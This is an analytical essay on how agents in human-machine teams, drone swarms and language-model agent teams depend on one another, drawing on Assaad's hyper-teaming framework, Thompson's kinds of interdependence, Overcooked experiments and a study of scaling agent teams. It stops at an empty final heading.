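# How agents in a team depend on one another, and what this does to safety

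## What a team of people and machines is

A human-machine team is a group of at least one person and at least one machine, usually with different abilities and jobs, working toward one goal. Armies are assembling such teams from soldiers, drones and driverless vehicles, and rescue services use them too. Companies have begun to give office work to groups of programs that pass results to one another while a person watches. In each case, what one member does or fails to do changes what the others can do, which researchers call interdependence. Interdependence is the reason to form a team, since the members can achieve together what none could alone, but it also means that a fault in one member can harm another.

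### Agents, teams and tools

An agent is anything that senses its situation and acts towards a goal, such as a rifleman, a drone or a piece of software. In *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article for the Australian Army Journal, Assaad (2025) requires that an agent can act independently, reacts to its environment, and pursues an identified goal through its actions. Independence comes in degrees, and is better judged for each action than for the agent as a whole. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter by an American scientific committee on military teams, describes autonomy in terms of whom the agent is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. A soldier who may act only on an order has little autonomy over that action. Even a spacecraft with simple software has a great deal of autonomy over shutting down if it puts itself into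 a safe mode when it detects a fault.

A team is two or more agents with distinct roles whose work serves one overall goal. An infantry soldier relies on a helmet, a map and a gun, but the National Academies committee does not count these as team members, because they have no interdependent capabilities and share no understanding with the soldier. Several people who each report separately to an officer and get separate orders back are not a team either. Membership seems to depend on how the agents' work fits together, not on whether they are people or machines.

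Some researchers still object to counting machines as team members. The committee discusses the objection of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who doubts that designers can deliver the perfect teammate and expects the word to mislead users. He prefers terms such as "supertools", which make clear that the machine serves the person. The committee conceded that the AI systems of its day fell well short of being good teammates. It kept the metaphor anyway, partly because armed forces have long worked with animals. It also pointed to the response to the 2021 condominium collapse in Surfside, Florida, which involved people, search dogs and drones. It added that calling a machine a teammate does not give it a person's authority or responsibility.

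Manufacturers use the team metaphor more freely. According to Defense News' *New human-machine interface will help Boxer punch above its weight* (2026), the Australian start-up Breaker Industries describes its software for directing drones by voice from an armoured vehicle as a "digital crew member". In a demonstration, a soldier with less than 30 minutes of training controlled a swarm of drones through the vehicle's standard headset while doing a crew commander's normal work. The name matters less for safety than it may seem, because the crew loses its view over the next hill if the drones drop out, whether the software is called a crew member or a tool.

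People in a team differ from machines in the sort of goal they have. Much of the literature uses the term "shared" goals, but Assaad objects to the word "shared". In her definition, human and machine agents work towards a system goal through a set of *aligned* goals. For example, a commander wants to know whether a village is safe to enter, while an image program only maximises a number its developers chose, such as the proportion of vehicles it labels correctly. The arrangement works only to the extent that a higher number serves the commander's purpose.

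### Swarms, and an invented team

A swarm is a group of machines of one type that coordinate by local rules, without a central plan for each machine. For example, each drone might keep a set distance from its neighbours and turn towards ground that none of them has covered. Together, these rules produce a search pattern that nobody planned. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Conceptualising Agency in Swarms* quotes the Army's definition of swarm intelligence, "the ability of a team of autonomous agents to collectively self-organise".

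Whether a swarm is one agent or many is partly a practical question. The Australian Army Research Centre post gives the example of surveillance drones that each cover one segment of an area. If one drone fails and the rest carry on with their own segments, the map has a hole in it, and the swarm is best thought of as many agents, each with a local goal. If the rest rearrange themselves to cover the gap, which engineers call self-healing, the swarm behaves as one agent with one global goal. Assaad concludes that neither description holds for all swarms and that the right one depends on the context. The same drones could presumably be either, depending on their software.

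In a fictional survey team, simpler than any an army would use in the field, ten identical drones map an area and a ground vehicle relays their radio signals. An analysis program reads the images and flags possible targets. A commander reviews what it flags and decides what to do, and a section of soldiers (a small infantry unit) acts on the decision. The ten drones form a swarm. The swarm fills one role among several in a human-machine team that also includes the vehicle, the program, the commander and the section.

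### When the members are language models

Programs can also form a team without any robots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, defines an AI agent as software that uses a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) to plan and carry out self-directed actions towards goals that people specify. Several agents can divide a job between them. Typically, a planner breaks a request into steps, a worker carries out each step (for example, by writing code or searching a database), and a checker reads the result and either passes it on or sends it back. In one example from *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent that processes new hires has to coordinate with agents that open computer accounts and set up payroll. In another, a customer-service department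 might use separate agents to sort enquiries, solve technical problems and deal with escalated complaints.

This group closely resembles the survey team. Both have distinct roles, an overall goal, and handovers, the points at which one agent's output becomes another's input. A worker's draft goes to the checker much as a drone's image goes to the analysis program. When a person sets the task and approves the result, the group is a human-machine team in the full sense.

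Robots differ from language-model agents in having bodies, which can overheat. *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that the temperature at an allied exercise in July 2026 reached 50.5 degrees Celsius and that the heat strained the lithium-ion batteries in drones and other robots. Units there also had to work through extensive signal jamming. Language-model agents have no batteries to overheat, but they do need computing power and permission to use their tools. Their messages are usually in ordinary prose, which can express almost anything but can also be ambiguous, whereas drones of one type can exchange data in one fixed format.

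Hardware also fixes roles, since a drone cannot become a ground vehicle. But a planner and a checker may be the same language model given different instructions. Such a team has varied roles, like a human-machine team, but identical members, like a swarm, so every member shares the model's weaknesses.

Teams also differ in who is in charge. An army team has a commander, and agents inside one company can at least work under common rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, deals with agents that interact across organisational boundaries, where one owner may control only some of the members. Tiberio Caetano, who co-wrote the study, had earlier said, as quoted in IT Brief Australia, that "a collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." He was speaking of language models, but the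 concern is not specific to them.

### The Army's hyper-teaming project

Hyper-teaming is the Australian Army's name for operations that combine swarms with human-machine teams. Assaad describes the project as bringing together robotic, autonomous and AI systems in the air and on the ground, mainly for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, which means finding out who and what is in an area. The robots identify targets together, report to their human teammates and sometimes advance alongside them. People decide the order of movement, the means of communication and the priorities for surveillance. Robots with enough autonomy may vary the order of movement when conditions change, within the limits of their functions.

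The public record of the trials is mostly news items from the Army's own department. The Australian Department of Defence's *A swarm of technological advances* (2023) describes a demonstration at Puckapunyal in June 2023 that used one swarm of drones for surveillance, another for jamming and a third of more than 200 drones with simulated weapons. In the scenario, robots running advanced AI then cleared the last 300 metres and distinguished dead, injured and surrendering enemies, but in the actual demonstration soldiers drove the robots by remote control.

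The Australian Department of Defence (2025) used the term "hyper-teaming" in a May report from a multinational exercise at Fort Irwin, California. Major Ben Peterson of the 1st Armoured Regiment gave the example of one controller using several ground and air machines at once, and said the aim was for one soldier to do what had previously taken many.

Two items from 2026 describe the same kind of work without using the word. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2026), operators in trials on Salisbury Plain in England launched up to six drones at a time, up from two in earlier exercises. The drones' software divided a sector among them, and they scanned it and sent back images, which is very nearly what the invented survey team does. At Cultana in South Australia, a battlegroup spent two weeks in May testing robots "at scale". Its radios pass signals from one to another in a mesh,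 with a satellite link for longer distances (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). None of these accounts gives a failure rate or describes what the rest of a team did when one machine dropped out.

### Assaad's framework and its three claims

Zena Assaad, a senior lecturer in engineering at the Australian National University, is the article's sole author. It appeared in the *Australian Army Journal*, Volume XXI, Number 2 (2025), with a notice that contributors' views are not necessarily the Army's, so the article's guidelines are advice rather than doctrine.

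Assaad contrasts human-machine teams with self-healing swarms. A human-machine team has members of several kinds, each with a role it can perform independently, but the team needs all of them to reach its goal. Somebody has to arrange who communicates with whom, when, and in what form, and the members need to know something of one another's roles, goals and limits. The members of a self-healing swarm are all of one kind, and none could operate successfully alone. The swarm manages its own communication and its own picture of the situation without a person's help. Both the team and the swarm need some assurance that safety-critical information is correct.

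Assaad reasons that swarms are generally more robust because their members cannot work alone, but that dependence by itself would make them fragile. Swarms are more likely robust because their members are interchangeable, so one drone can take over an identical drone's segment. Later in the article, she describes critical points at which one agent cannot fulfil its role without the work of another. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every member of a human-machine team can perform its role independently. In the survey team, for example, the analysis program has nothing to analyse if the ground vehicle stops relaying.

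She offers five guidelines for enlarging such teams safely. Under *agency*, planners decide whether the swarm is one agent or many. Under *goals*, they define local or global goals to match and decide how to monitor completion. Each goal should be specific, have a time limit, and have a yes-or-no test of whether the team has met it. A time limit is needed because one agent may return its data in 10 minutes and another in 30, by which time the data no longer form a coherent picture. Under *information*, planners identify what is safety-critical and how to assure it in the time available. Under *communication*, they choose the channels and how to manage them. Under *interdependencies*, they map who relies on whom, then mark and monitor the critical points.

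For the survey team, this would mean knowing before launch whether nine drones can cover for a tenth, how old an image can get before the program should discard it, who confirms a flagged target before the section moves, and what everyone does if the relay fails.

Assaad adapted the list from her earlier model for human-machine teams, replacing trust with interdependence. She left trust for a separate study and calls the two concepts closely related. But one agent can depend on another without trusting it. The section, for example, depends on the relay vehicle whether or not its soldiers trust the vehicle or even know it is there.

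She is less precise about size. She writes that combining a swarm with a human-machine team makes communication "exponentially" more complex, but she offers no calculation. The number of possible pairs among *n* members is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which grows quadratically, not exponentially. The survey team has 14 members if the section counts as one, and so 91 possible pairs; with 28 members it would have 378. Doubling the team roughly quadruples the possible links, which still makes them hard to manage.

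The guideline on interdependencies is based on three claims. First, cooperation between agents creates "flow-on effects", some constructive and others disruptive. Second, when one agent operates ineffectively, the consequences for others are significant. Third, commanders must understand how agents are linked and what may happen when an agent, human or not, does something unexpected or wrong.

A flow-on effect, or knock-on effect, is a change in other agents' results caused by one agent's action, error or absence. Assaad does not define "constructive" or "disruptive", but a constructive effect can be read as one that moves the team towards its goal within its safety limits, and a disruptive effect as one that does not. A hasty report that sends the section to its objective sooner, but across ground that no drone has surveyed, would then be disruptive even if nobody is harmed.

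All three claims are plausible, but the article tests none of them. Assaad argues from the literature on swarms, teamwork and systems theory, and applies the guidelines to hyper-teaming by reasoning, without an experiment or data from the trials. The passage that contains the claims cites no sources. It also does not classify the links that a commander is supposed to map. The section depends on the commander's decision, the commander depends on the program's flags, and the program depends on the vehicle's signal, but these dependencies are far from obviously of the same kind.

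## The ways team members depend on one another

Agent A depends on agent B when A's success or safety changes with what B does. The test is whether A would fare differently if B did its job well, did it badly, or stopped, while everything else in the operation stayed the same. By this test, the survey team's analysis program depends on the ground vehicle.

Two team members are interdependent when each depends on the other, either directly or through the overall goal. Two people carrying a couch depend on each other directly. The vehicle and the program are interdependent only through the goal. The vehicle can relay images while the program is down, but the images don't help the mission if nobody analyses them. Even when two members depend on each other for success, only one may depend on the other for safety. A wrong flag from the program can get soldiers killed, but a mistake by the soldiers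 doesn't harm the program.

Agents can interact without depending on each other. Two drones may exchange positions every second but never use the information, because they fly too far apart to collide. An agent can also depend on another without interacting with it, as a team may depend on a relay vehicle.

*Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), a paper from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, quotes Malone and Crowston's definition of coordination as "the act of managing interdependencies between activities". Some dependencies need more coordination than others. Two people lifting a couch need to agree on a signal, such as "lift on 3", while two people sharing a hammer need only notice when it is free. If the people sharing the hammer fail to coordinate, they still depend on each other, and one of them has to wait.

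Sharing an environment does not necessarily make teams depend on one another either. Two teams in the same valley can ignore each other until they use the same radio frequency and can drown out each other's signals. *Interdependence design principles in practice* points out that information is usually easier to share than physical things, because it is easy to copy. Two programs can read the same image at once, but two teams cannot use the same drone in different places at the same time.

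### Pooled, sequential and reciprocal

The organisation theorist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence in *Organizations in Action* (1967), and researchers on human-machine teams still use his terms. In *pooled* interdependence, members draw on or add to a common stock, but no work passes between them. In *sequential* interdependence, one member's output is the next one's input. In *reciprocal* interdependence, members adjust to one another as work or information passes back and forth.

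The survey team contains all three, depending on how its owners set it up:

| Link | What the members share or hand over | Kind | What would change the kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and drone | One map, and the vehicle's capacity to relay | Pooled, if each keeps to its own segment | Reciprocal if they adjust to one another's positions or cover one another's gaps |
| Drone to vehicle | Images | Sequential | Reciprocal if the vehicle moves to keep the drones in range and they wait for it |
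| Vehicle to program | Images | Sequential | Reciprocal if the program asks for lost images again |
| Program to commander | Flagged targets | Sequential | Reciprocal if the commander's corrections alter what the program flags next |
| Commander to section | A decision | Sequential | Reciprocal if the section reports back and the commander revises the order |

Of the 91 possible pairs in this team, 45 are pairs of drones and 13 are direct handovers (ten from the drones to the vehicle, and three later handovers). The remaining 33 pairs, such as a drone and the section, have no direct contact but are still sequentially dependent through the members between them, because a blurred image can lead to an unexpected ambush.

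Thompson's kinds of interdependence are useful because each calls for different management. He matched pooled interdependence with standard rules, sequential interdependence with plans and schedules, and reciprocal interdependence with continual mutual adjustment. According to *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019), he held that organisations use committees to handle sequential links that they cannot contain within one department, and task forces or project groups to handle reciprocal ones. In the survey team, drones with fixed segments may need only a common image format. A commander who keeps revising orders needs an open channel to the section.

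Thompson also ranked the kinds of interdependence, with pooled the weakest and reciprocal the strongest. Victor and Blackburn (1987) objected in *Interdependence* that a ranking does not show how much stronger one kind is than another. They cite other critics who had asked whether three pooled interdependencies amount to more or less than one reciprocal interdependence.

Their alternative is a number between 0 (independent) and 1 (completely dependent), which they calculate from three sorts of control over A's results. B has *fate control* if B's action changes A's result whatever A does. B has *behaviour control* if B's action changes which action is best for A. A has *reflexive control* to the extent that A's own action settles the result. With *F*, *B* and *R* for the sizes of these effects, A's dependence is

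(*F*² + *B*²) / (*F*² + *B*² + *R*²).

In Victor and Blackburn's example, a sales manager and a credit manager both consider an order from a customer with an unknown credit record. The sales manager gains 5 if the credit manager approves the order, whatever he does himself, so his dependence on her is 1. The credit manager loses 4 by approving a risky order but gains 2 by making the same decision as the sales manager. Victor and Blackburn put her dependence on him at 0.33, but their printed formula gives 4/20, or 0.2. The formula gives 0.33 only without the squares. Either way, she depends on him much less than he depends on her.

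Victor and Blackburn treat units in pooled interdependence as having only reflexive control, which makes the index zero. That seems wrong for drones that share a relay. If one drone fills the channel with useless video, the others' images arrive late or not at all, although no drone hands anything to another. The drones depend on one another through the shared channel, and a diagram showing only handovers would leave this out.

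### What an agent could do without

Thompson's kinds describe how work moves, but not whether a member could manage without it. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) addresses that question as part of a method for designing robots that work closely with people. It defines *capacity* as everything an agent needs to do an activity competently by itself: knowledge, skills, abilities, and resources such as time and battery charge. An agent that lacks some of this is dependent in this sense, even if there is nobody to help it. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that the parties use to manage these dependencies.

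This use of "dependence" differs from the one above, which always involves a second agent. The two often overlap, because a gap in one agent's capacity is a common reason for relying on another. Distinguishing them still helps to explain why dependencies multiply. A blind person who cannot navigate alone may work with a guide dog, which creates a new need to direct the dog. Likewise, a relay vehicle extends the range of the survey drones, but somebody must then keep the vehicle fuelled and within reach.

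Johnson and colleagues call a dependence *required*, or hard, when the joint activity cannot go ahead without it, as when a railway wagon needs an engine. A dependence is *opportunistic*, or soft, when an agent could manage alone but would do better with help. Their examples of opportunistic dependence are mostly remarks between teammates, such as "I'm running late" or "Watch your step". In the survey team, the program's need for images is required. A soldier's warning that fog is coming in is opportunistic, since the commander could carry on without it, though perhaps with worse results. They also say that how a team handles opportunistic dependences often separates great teams from good ones, but this is an observation, and they give no measurements.

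Members can use either sort of link only if they can observe, predict and direct one another. *Observability* means that others can see and interpret an agent's relevant status and knowledge. *Predictability* means that others can reasonably rely on an agent's actions when they plan their own. *Directability* means that agents can influence one another's behaviour, through anything from an order to a suggestion. The aim is to have enough of each, but more is not always better, since too much information can also be a problem.

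A robot built by the roboticist Terrence Fong shows how these requirements arise when one team member depends on another. The robot could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive over one. When unsure, it sent a picture to a person's handheld computer with a yes-or-no question, and if no answer came in time, it decided for itself. The person had to see the obstacle (observability), and the answer had to change what the robot did (directability). The robot also had to ask reliably whenever it needed help (predictability), or the person would have had to watch it all the time.

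Johnson and colleagues tried their method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot as it crossed rough ground, connected a hose and drove a car. A network delay of at least half a second made it impractical for them to help the robot balance. The researchers' team came first of the 26 that qualified, with 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up had 39.

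The team first automated grasping the hose by recording a successful sequence of movements and replaying it. This failed repeatedly, because the robot could not check its own grip and the replay gave the operator no chance to check it either. The engineers then made the replay pause at each step and show what was coming next, which added observability and predictability. The operator could now see a mistake coming, but could only abort and start again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. Over five runs of the hose task, half of the 50 scripts ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time.

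The contest is encouraging evidence but not proof, because the researchers were judging their own method and their team may have won for other reasons, such as better walking software. The account of the hose is more convincing than the ranking because it shows what went wrong when a particular link was missing. It also shows how hard it can be to tell in advance which links are needed. The operators used an on-screen model of the arm for 99% of arm commands, but three of the five hose runs would have failed without the older joint-by-joint controls they used for the other 1%.

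### The dispute over levels of autonomy

Designers have often approached these questions by asking how autonomous a machine should be. The usual scale comes from a 1978 study of underwater robots by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, and its familiar short form has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

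In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that levels of autonomy are the wrong basis for designing a team. One objection is that the levels do not form a true scale. A machine that decides which options a person sees may have more power over the outcome than the person who chooses between them, even though choosing sounds like the bigger job. Another is that autonomy depends on how the task is defined, since almost any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough task. A driverless car that can follow an empty road but cannot handle traffic is semi-autonomous at driving and fully autonomous at following empty roads.

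Johnson and colleagues object mainly that levels describe a machine's independence and leave out what the rest of the team loses or gains when it changes. Suppose a computer used to list options and wait, and a designer now lets it choose one unasked. The computer has moved up the scale, but the person can no longer decide when the choice happens, which makes the system less directable, and may no longer see the rejected options, which would make it less transparent. Neither loss is visible from the level number. Johnson and colleagues say the number also doesn't help a designer decide what to build, so the designer can only try one version, then another, and compare the results.

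Defenders of levels have several good answers, some of which appear in the same article. Sheridan and Verplank offered their table for "a single elemental decisive step", not for a whole team or mission. The original table ran to three pages, with separate columns for what the person does and what the computer does, and arrows between them. Later writers reduced it to a list of what the computer does. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens applied the levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, so a machine could be highly autonomous in analysis and have no authority to act. This answers much of the complaint that the scale lumps different functions together. They also proposed judging a design by how well people perform with it.

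Levels also specify who has the final say, which a commander needs to know. Suppose the survey team's analysis program can send a drone down for a closer look at a target. At level 5, the program waits for the commander's approval, so a broken radio link keeps the drone where it is. At level 6, the program sends the drone unless the commander objects in time, so the same broken link lets the drone descend. This difference is important for safety, but it becomes visible only when someone asks what each member depends on. The two approaches seem compatible, since a level can specify who decides one step and an analysis of dependence can show how that choice affects everyone else.

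### Measuring dependence in a kitchen

The definitions so far require a person to judge what depends on what. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, propose one that a computer can apply to a record of what two agents did. They describe each action by its *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before an agent can take it, and its *effects*, the facts that it makes true or false. An interdependence is a pair of actions by different agents, a *giver* and a *receiver*. If *g* is the giver's action and *r* is the receiver's later action, the condition is

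add(*g*) ⊆ pre(*r*),

where add(*g*) is the set of facts that *g* makes true and pre(*r*) is the set of preconditions of *r*. In other words, the giver brings about something that the receiver's action needs.

Each pair involves an object, and the pair is *constructive* if it is both *goal-reaching* and *non-looping*. It is goal-reaching if the object's final state is part of the team's goal. It is non-looping if the giver does not later get the object back in the same state and the receiver did not have it in that state earlier. This excludes agents that pass an object back and forth without making progress.

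The researchers apply this to *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks make onion soup. One cook puts an onion on a counter, which makes "onion on counter" true. The other picks it up, which requires "onion on counter" to be true, so the two actions form an interdependent pair. If the second cook puts the onion in the pot and it ends up in a finished soup, the pair is goal-reaching. If the first cook also never takes the raw onion back, and the second had not held it before, the pair is non-looping as well, and the handover is constructive. If the second cook had instead returned the onion to the counter for the first to pick up again, the players would have interacted just as much without making progress on the soup.

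The formula is stricter than the idea behind it. Putting down an onion also frees the first cook's hands, but picking up the onion doesn't require the first cook's hands to be free. If the description of the game included free hands as an effect, the formula, read literally, would reject the example. The result therefore depends on which facts the researchers choose to describe.

Biswas and colleagues tested four AI agents, known as COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, whose developers had trained them to play with unfamiliar partners. They recruited 36 students, used five in a pilot, and had 31 in the final study. In one kitchen, neither player could make soup alone. In the other, cooperation was optional. The averages for pairs of one person and one AI agent were as follows, where an "ignored offer" is a handover that the person started and the AI agent did not complete:

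| AI agent | Score, optional | Constructive handovers, optional | Ignored offers, optional | Score, required | Constructive handovers, required | Ignored offers, required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

Teams that made more constructive handovers had higher scores where cooperation was required (a correlation of 0.81), but the correlation was only 0.19 where it was optional. When each agent played with a copy of itself in a kitchen where cooperation was optional, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE's pair made about ten constructive handovers and HSP's fewer than two. Their equal scores therefore did not reflect how much each pair cooperated.

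The high correlation in the required kitchen is unsurprising, since players there cannot score without handovers. The result from the optional kitchen matters more, but it does not prove that the AI agents were bad partners, because working separately can be a sensible way to make soup. Some of the "ignored" offers may also not have been offers, since a player might put down an onion just to free a hand. Stronger evidence comes from a test with a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter for the AI agent to collect. COLE ignored 89% of these offers and MEP 76%, while HSP and FCP ignored them all.

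The measure is also narrower than the everyday idea of dependence. It counts handovers that took place even if the receiver could easily have fetched the onion, so it shows that agents used each other's help, not that they needed it. Biswas and colleagues designed it for sequential and reciprocal links, not pooled ones. A shouted warning that prevents a collision would not count unless the game's description included it.

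In a preliminary experiment, the researchers gave three of the agents a bonus during training for constructive handovers. The agents made more of them, and their task scores stayed about the same. The researchers regard this as an improvement because the agents learned to cooperate without doing worse at the task. But a pair that relies on more handovers for the same score also has more points at which one player can fail the other. Whether the extra handovers are worth that risk depends on the purpose of the cooperation, and we can't judge it from scores in a game where neither player ever fails.

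### Depending on enough members

Self-healing swarms are a harder test of these ideas because their members' dependence on one another ought to make them fragile. Yet Assaad writes in *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* that the members cannot work alone and that swarms are "therefore" more robust. The survey she quotes makes a slightly weaker claim, that individual robots "likely" could not succeed by themselves.

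The puzzle goes away once we separate dependence on a particular member from dependence on having enough members. Suppose a commander launches *n* drones and needs *k* of them to cover the area in time. If no drone can do the job alone, *k* is at least 2. The swarm's robustness comes from its *n* − *k* spares. A swarm whose members are useless alone can therefore survive several losses if it has enough spares, but if it has none, the first loss ruins the mission. Robustness does not follow from the inability to work alone, so Assaad's "therefore" is a mistake, even though both of her claims can be true.

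Suppose, for example, that each of ten drones has a 90% chance of lasting the whole flight, and that they fail independently. If each drone has its own segment and no other drone can cover it, the chance of a complete map is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If any eight drones can do the work of ten, the chance rises to about 93%. The individual drones are no more reliable than before, but they have to adjust to one another far more. Thompson would have ranked the drones with fixed segments as less interdependent, because their links are pooled while those of the self-healing swarm are reciprocal. His ranking may indicate how much coordination a group needs, but it doesn't measure the group's risk of failure.

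The swarm's spare drones can't make up for failures elsewhere in the survey team. There is only one ground vehicle, and if it too has a 90% chance of lasting, the chance of getting a complete map to the program falls to about 84%. A second vehicle that could relay everything by itself would raise that to about 92%. These figures assume that a failed drone stops and that any working drone can reach any gap in time. They don't cover a drone that keeps flying and sends false images, or the loss of two neighbouring drones at the far edge of the area.

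Dependence on enough members is easy to miss when checking agents in pairs. If the self-healing swarm loses any one of its ten drones, the other nine can still give the program its map. By the test at the start of this section, the program therefore does not depend on any single drone. But if the swarm loses three, the map has a hole in it. A commander's diagram of who relies on whom therefore needs to show groups as well as pairs, and how many members each group can lose and still do its job.

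That number changes during the flight. After two drones fail, the swarm has no spares, and the program depends on each of the remaining eight as much as on the vehicle. The map may look as complete as it did at launch, so the commander needs a count of the working drones as well as their pictures.

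## When working together helps and when it harms

Losing a drone costs the survey team nothing while the swarm has spares, but the same loss leaves a hole in the map once they are gone. The size of a knock-on effect therefore depends on the state of the rest of the team. To measure it, we can apply the test for dependence to a single act, by comparing two versions of the operation that start out the same, one with the act and one without. If *V* is some measure of the team's result, such as the share of the area it maps in an hour, the effect of an act *a* is

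*V*(with *a*) − *V*(without *a*).

The difference between the two versions includes any change in how the other members react. If a drone drops out and its neighbours spread out to cover the gap, the effect of the loss is whatever gap remains. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies the same idea to the design of AI teams. Someone comparing two designs that differ by one agent needs to consider only what the extra agent changes, and can weigh that against its cost.

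In the formula, "without *a*" can mean that a healthy member takes *a*'s place or that no one does. Suppose the ground vehicle relays images at half its normal speed. It holds the team back compared with a healthy vehicle, but it helps compared with no vehicle, because it still gets images through. An engineer deciding whether to repair the vehicle needs the first comparison, and a commander deciding whether to leave it behind needs the second. Two people who disagree about whether a member "helped" may be making different comparisons.

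### One link, two effects

The link between the analysis program and the commander can both help and harm the team in a single flight. Suppose the drones send back 300 images and the commander needs 20 seconds to study each. Without the program, the job takes 100 minutes. The program flags 30 images, and the commander studies only those, which takes ten minutes. But one of the 270 unflagged images shows a rocket launcher under a net. The commander would have spotted it without the program, but now sends the section towards it.

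Whether the link's effect is constructive depends partly on the team's safety limits. If a person must look at every image of the route before the section moves, relying on the flags broke that rule, and the effect would have been disruptive even if no launcher had been there. If the limit is a maximum chance of missing a weapon, we need to know how often the program misses one and how often a commander does after looking at images for 100 minutes. Delay also adds risk, because vehicles may have moved by the time the commander reaches the last image.

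One flight can mislead us about the value of a link. A commander may be right to rely on a program that misses one launcher in a thousand, but the program will eventually miss one, and its effect that day will be disruptive. People investigating a loss need to know what would have happened that day, while people planning the next operation need the average over many days and some idea of how bad the worst ones are.

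The verdict also depends on whose goal we use. The program's developers may judge it by the proportion of vehicles it labels correctly. If trucks are far more common than launchers, an update that recognises ordinary trucks better and launchers slightly worse would raise that proportion. But the commander, who cares mostly about launchers, would probably want the old version back. The people who live in the area also have interests, although they belong to no team. A mission that goes perfectly for the army could still damage their homes, and the team's safety limits protect them only if somebody includes their interests in those limits.

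In *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, Assaad writes that planners should judge a risk by its effects on both the individual agent and the wider operation. This is sensible, but planners can do it only after deciding which results matter and how much danger is acceptable.

### Comparing teams with single agents

Researchers can compare a single software agent with a team fairly directly by giving both the same task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this with language-model agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The 2026 revision covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. One model was no longer available for two of the sets, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure.

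The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an *independent* team, three agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In a *centralized* team, a coordinator divided the work among three agents and checked their results. In a *decentralized* team, three agents debated one another for three rounds. A *hybrid* team had a coordinator but also let the other agents exchange some messages directly. Every arrangement had the same instructions and tools, and roughly the same total computing.

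The results varied greatly by task. The percentage changes in the table are relative to the single agent, so +80.8% in finance means that the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
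| Office work with many software tools | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Jobs typed at a computer's command line | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |
| Repairing faults in software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Across all of these, the average change was −0.3%, which obscures large effects in both directions. Teams nearly doubled the success rate on one set of tasks and cut it by more than two thirds on another.

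The records of what the agents did suggest that working together helped with questions about a company's finances because these questions split easily. One agent read news and regulatory developments, another searched the company's official filings, and a third looked at its operations, while the coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks in sequence and covered less.

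The Minecraft tasks don't split in this way. A single agent made a wall of diorite, a kind of stone, in three steps: it looked up the recipe, placed six blocks on a grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took an instant, and every agent could already see the inventory, so two of the three jobs were pointless. The agents then spent part of their limited computing telling one another about them.

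In Thompson's terms, the finance work is mostly pooled and the Minecraft work is sequential. Kim and colleagues similarly conclude that the order in which steps must happen matters more than the task's difficulty. Their example is persuasive, but the two sets of tasks may differ in many other ways.

Holding total computing equal makes the Minecraft experiment fair, but it also limits what the experiment can show. A third agent could work only by taking computing from the other two, so the result shows a risk of dividing a fixed budget. It is not evidence that an extra machine makes a survey worse, because a tenth drone brings its own battery and camera. The comparison does hold for the relay, which the drone shares with the others.

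Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. This makes sense, because a good agent leaves little for a team to improve, while the team still has to spend effort coordinating. They describe this as their most robust finding, but the statistics behind that description seem to support a different finding, that teams do well on tasks where single agents also do well. That finding passed their strictest check, but the one that bears on the rule, that extra agents help less on such tasks, did not (*p* = 0.105).

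A separate test provides better support. The rule held for 15 of its 16 combinations of model and task set, but these covered only software repair and command-line jobs. Each set had only 20 tasks, so the success rate for any one combination could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The office tasks are also an exception to the rule, since single agents succeeded on 62.9% of them and decentralized teams still did slightly better.

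The study's findings on team size are inconsistent. Kim and colleagues calculate that once a team grows beyond three or four agents, each has too little computing left for its own reasoning. Yet when they tried teams of up to nine with an older Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, teams of seven did best. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), whose title refers to Frederick Brooks's book on why adding programmers can delay a project, reports an optimum of about eight agents for building web applications. This is the team size at which each agent processed the least text, so teams of eight may or may not have built the best applications.

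### What "17 times the errors" means

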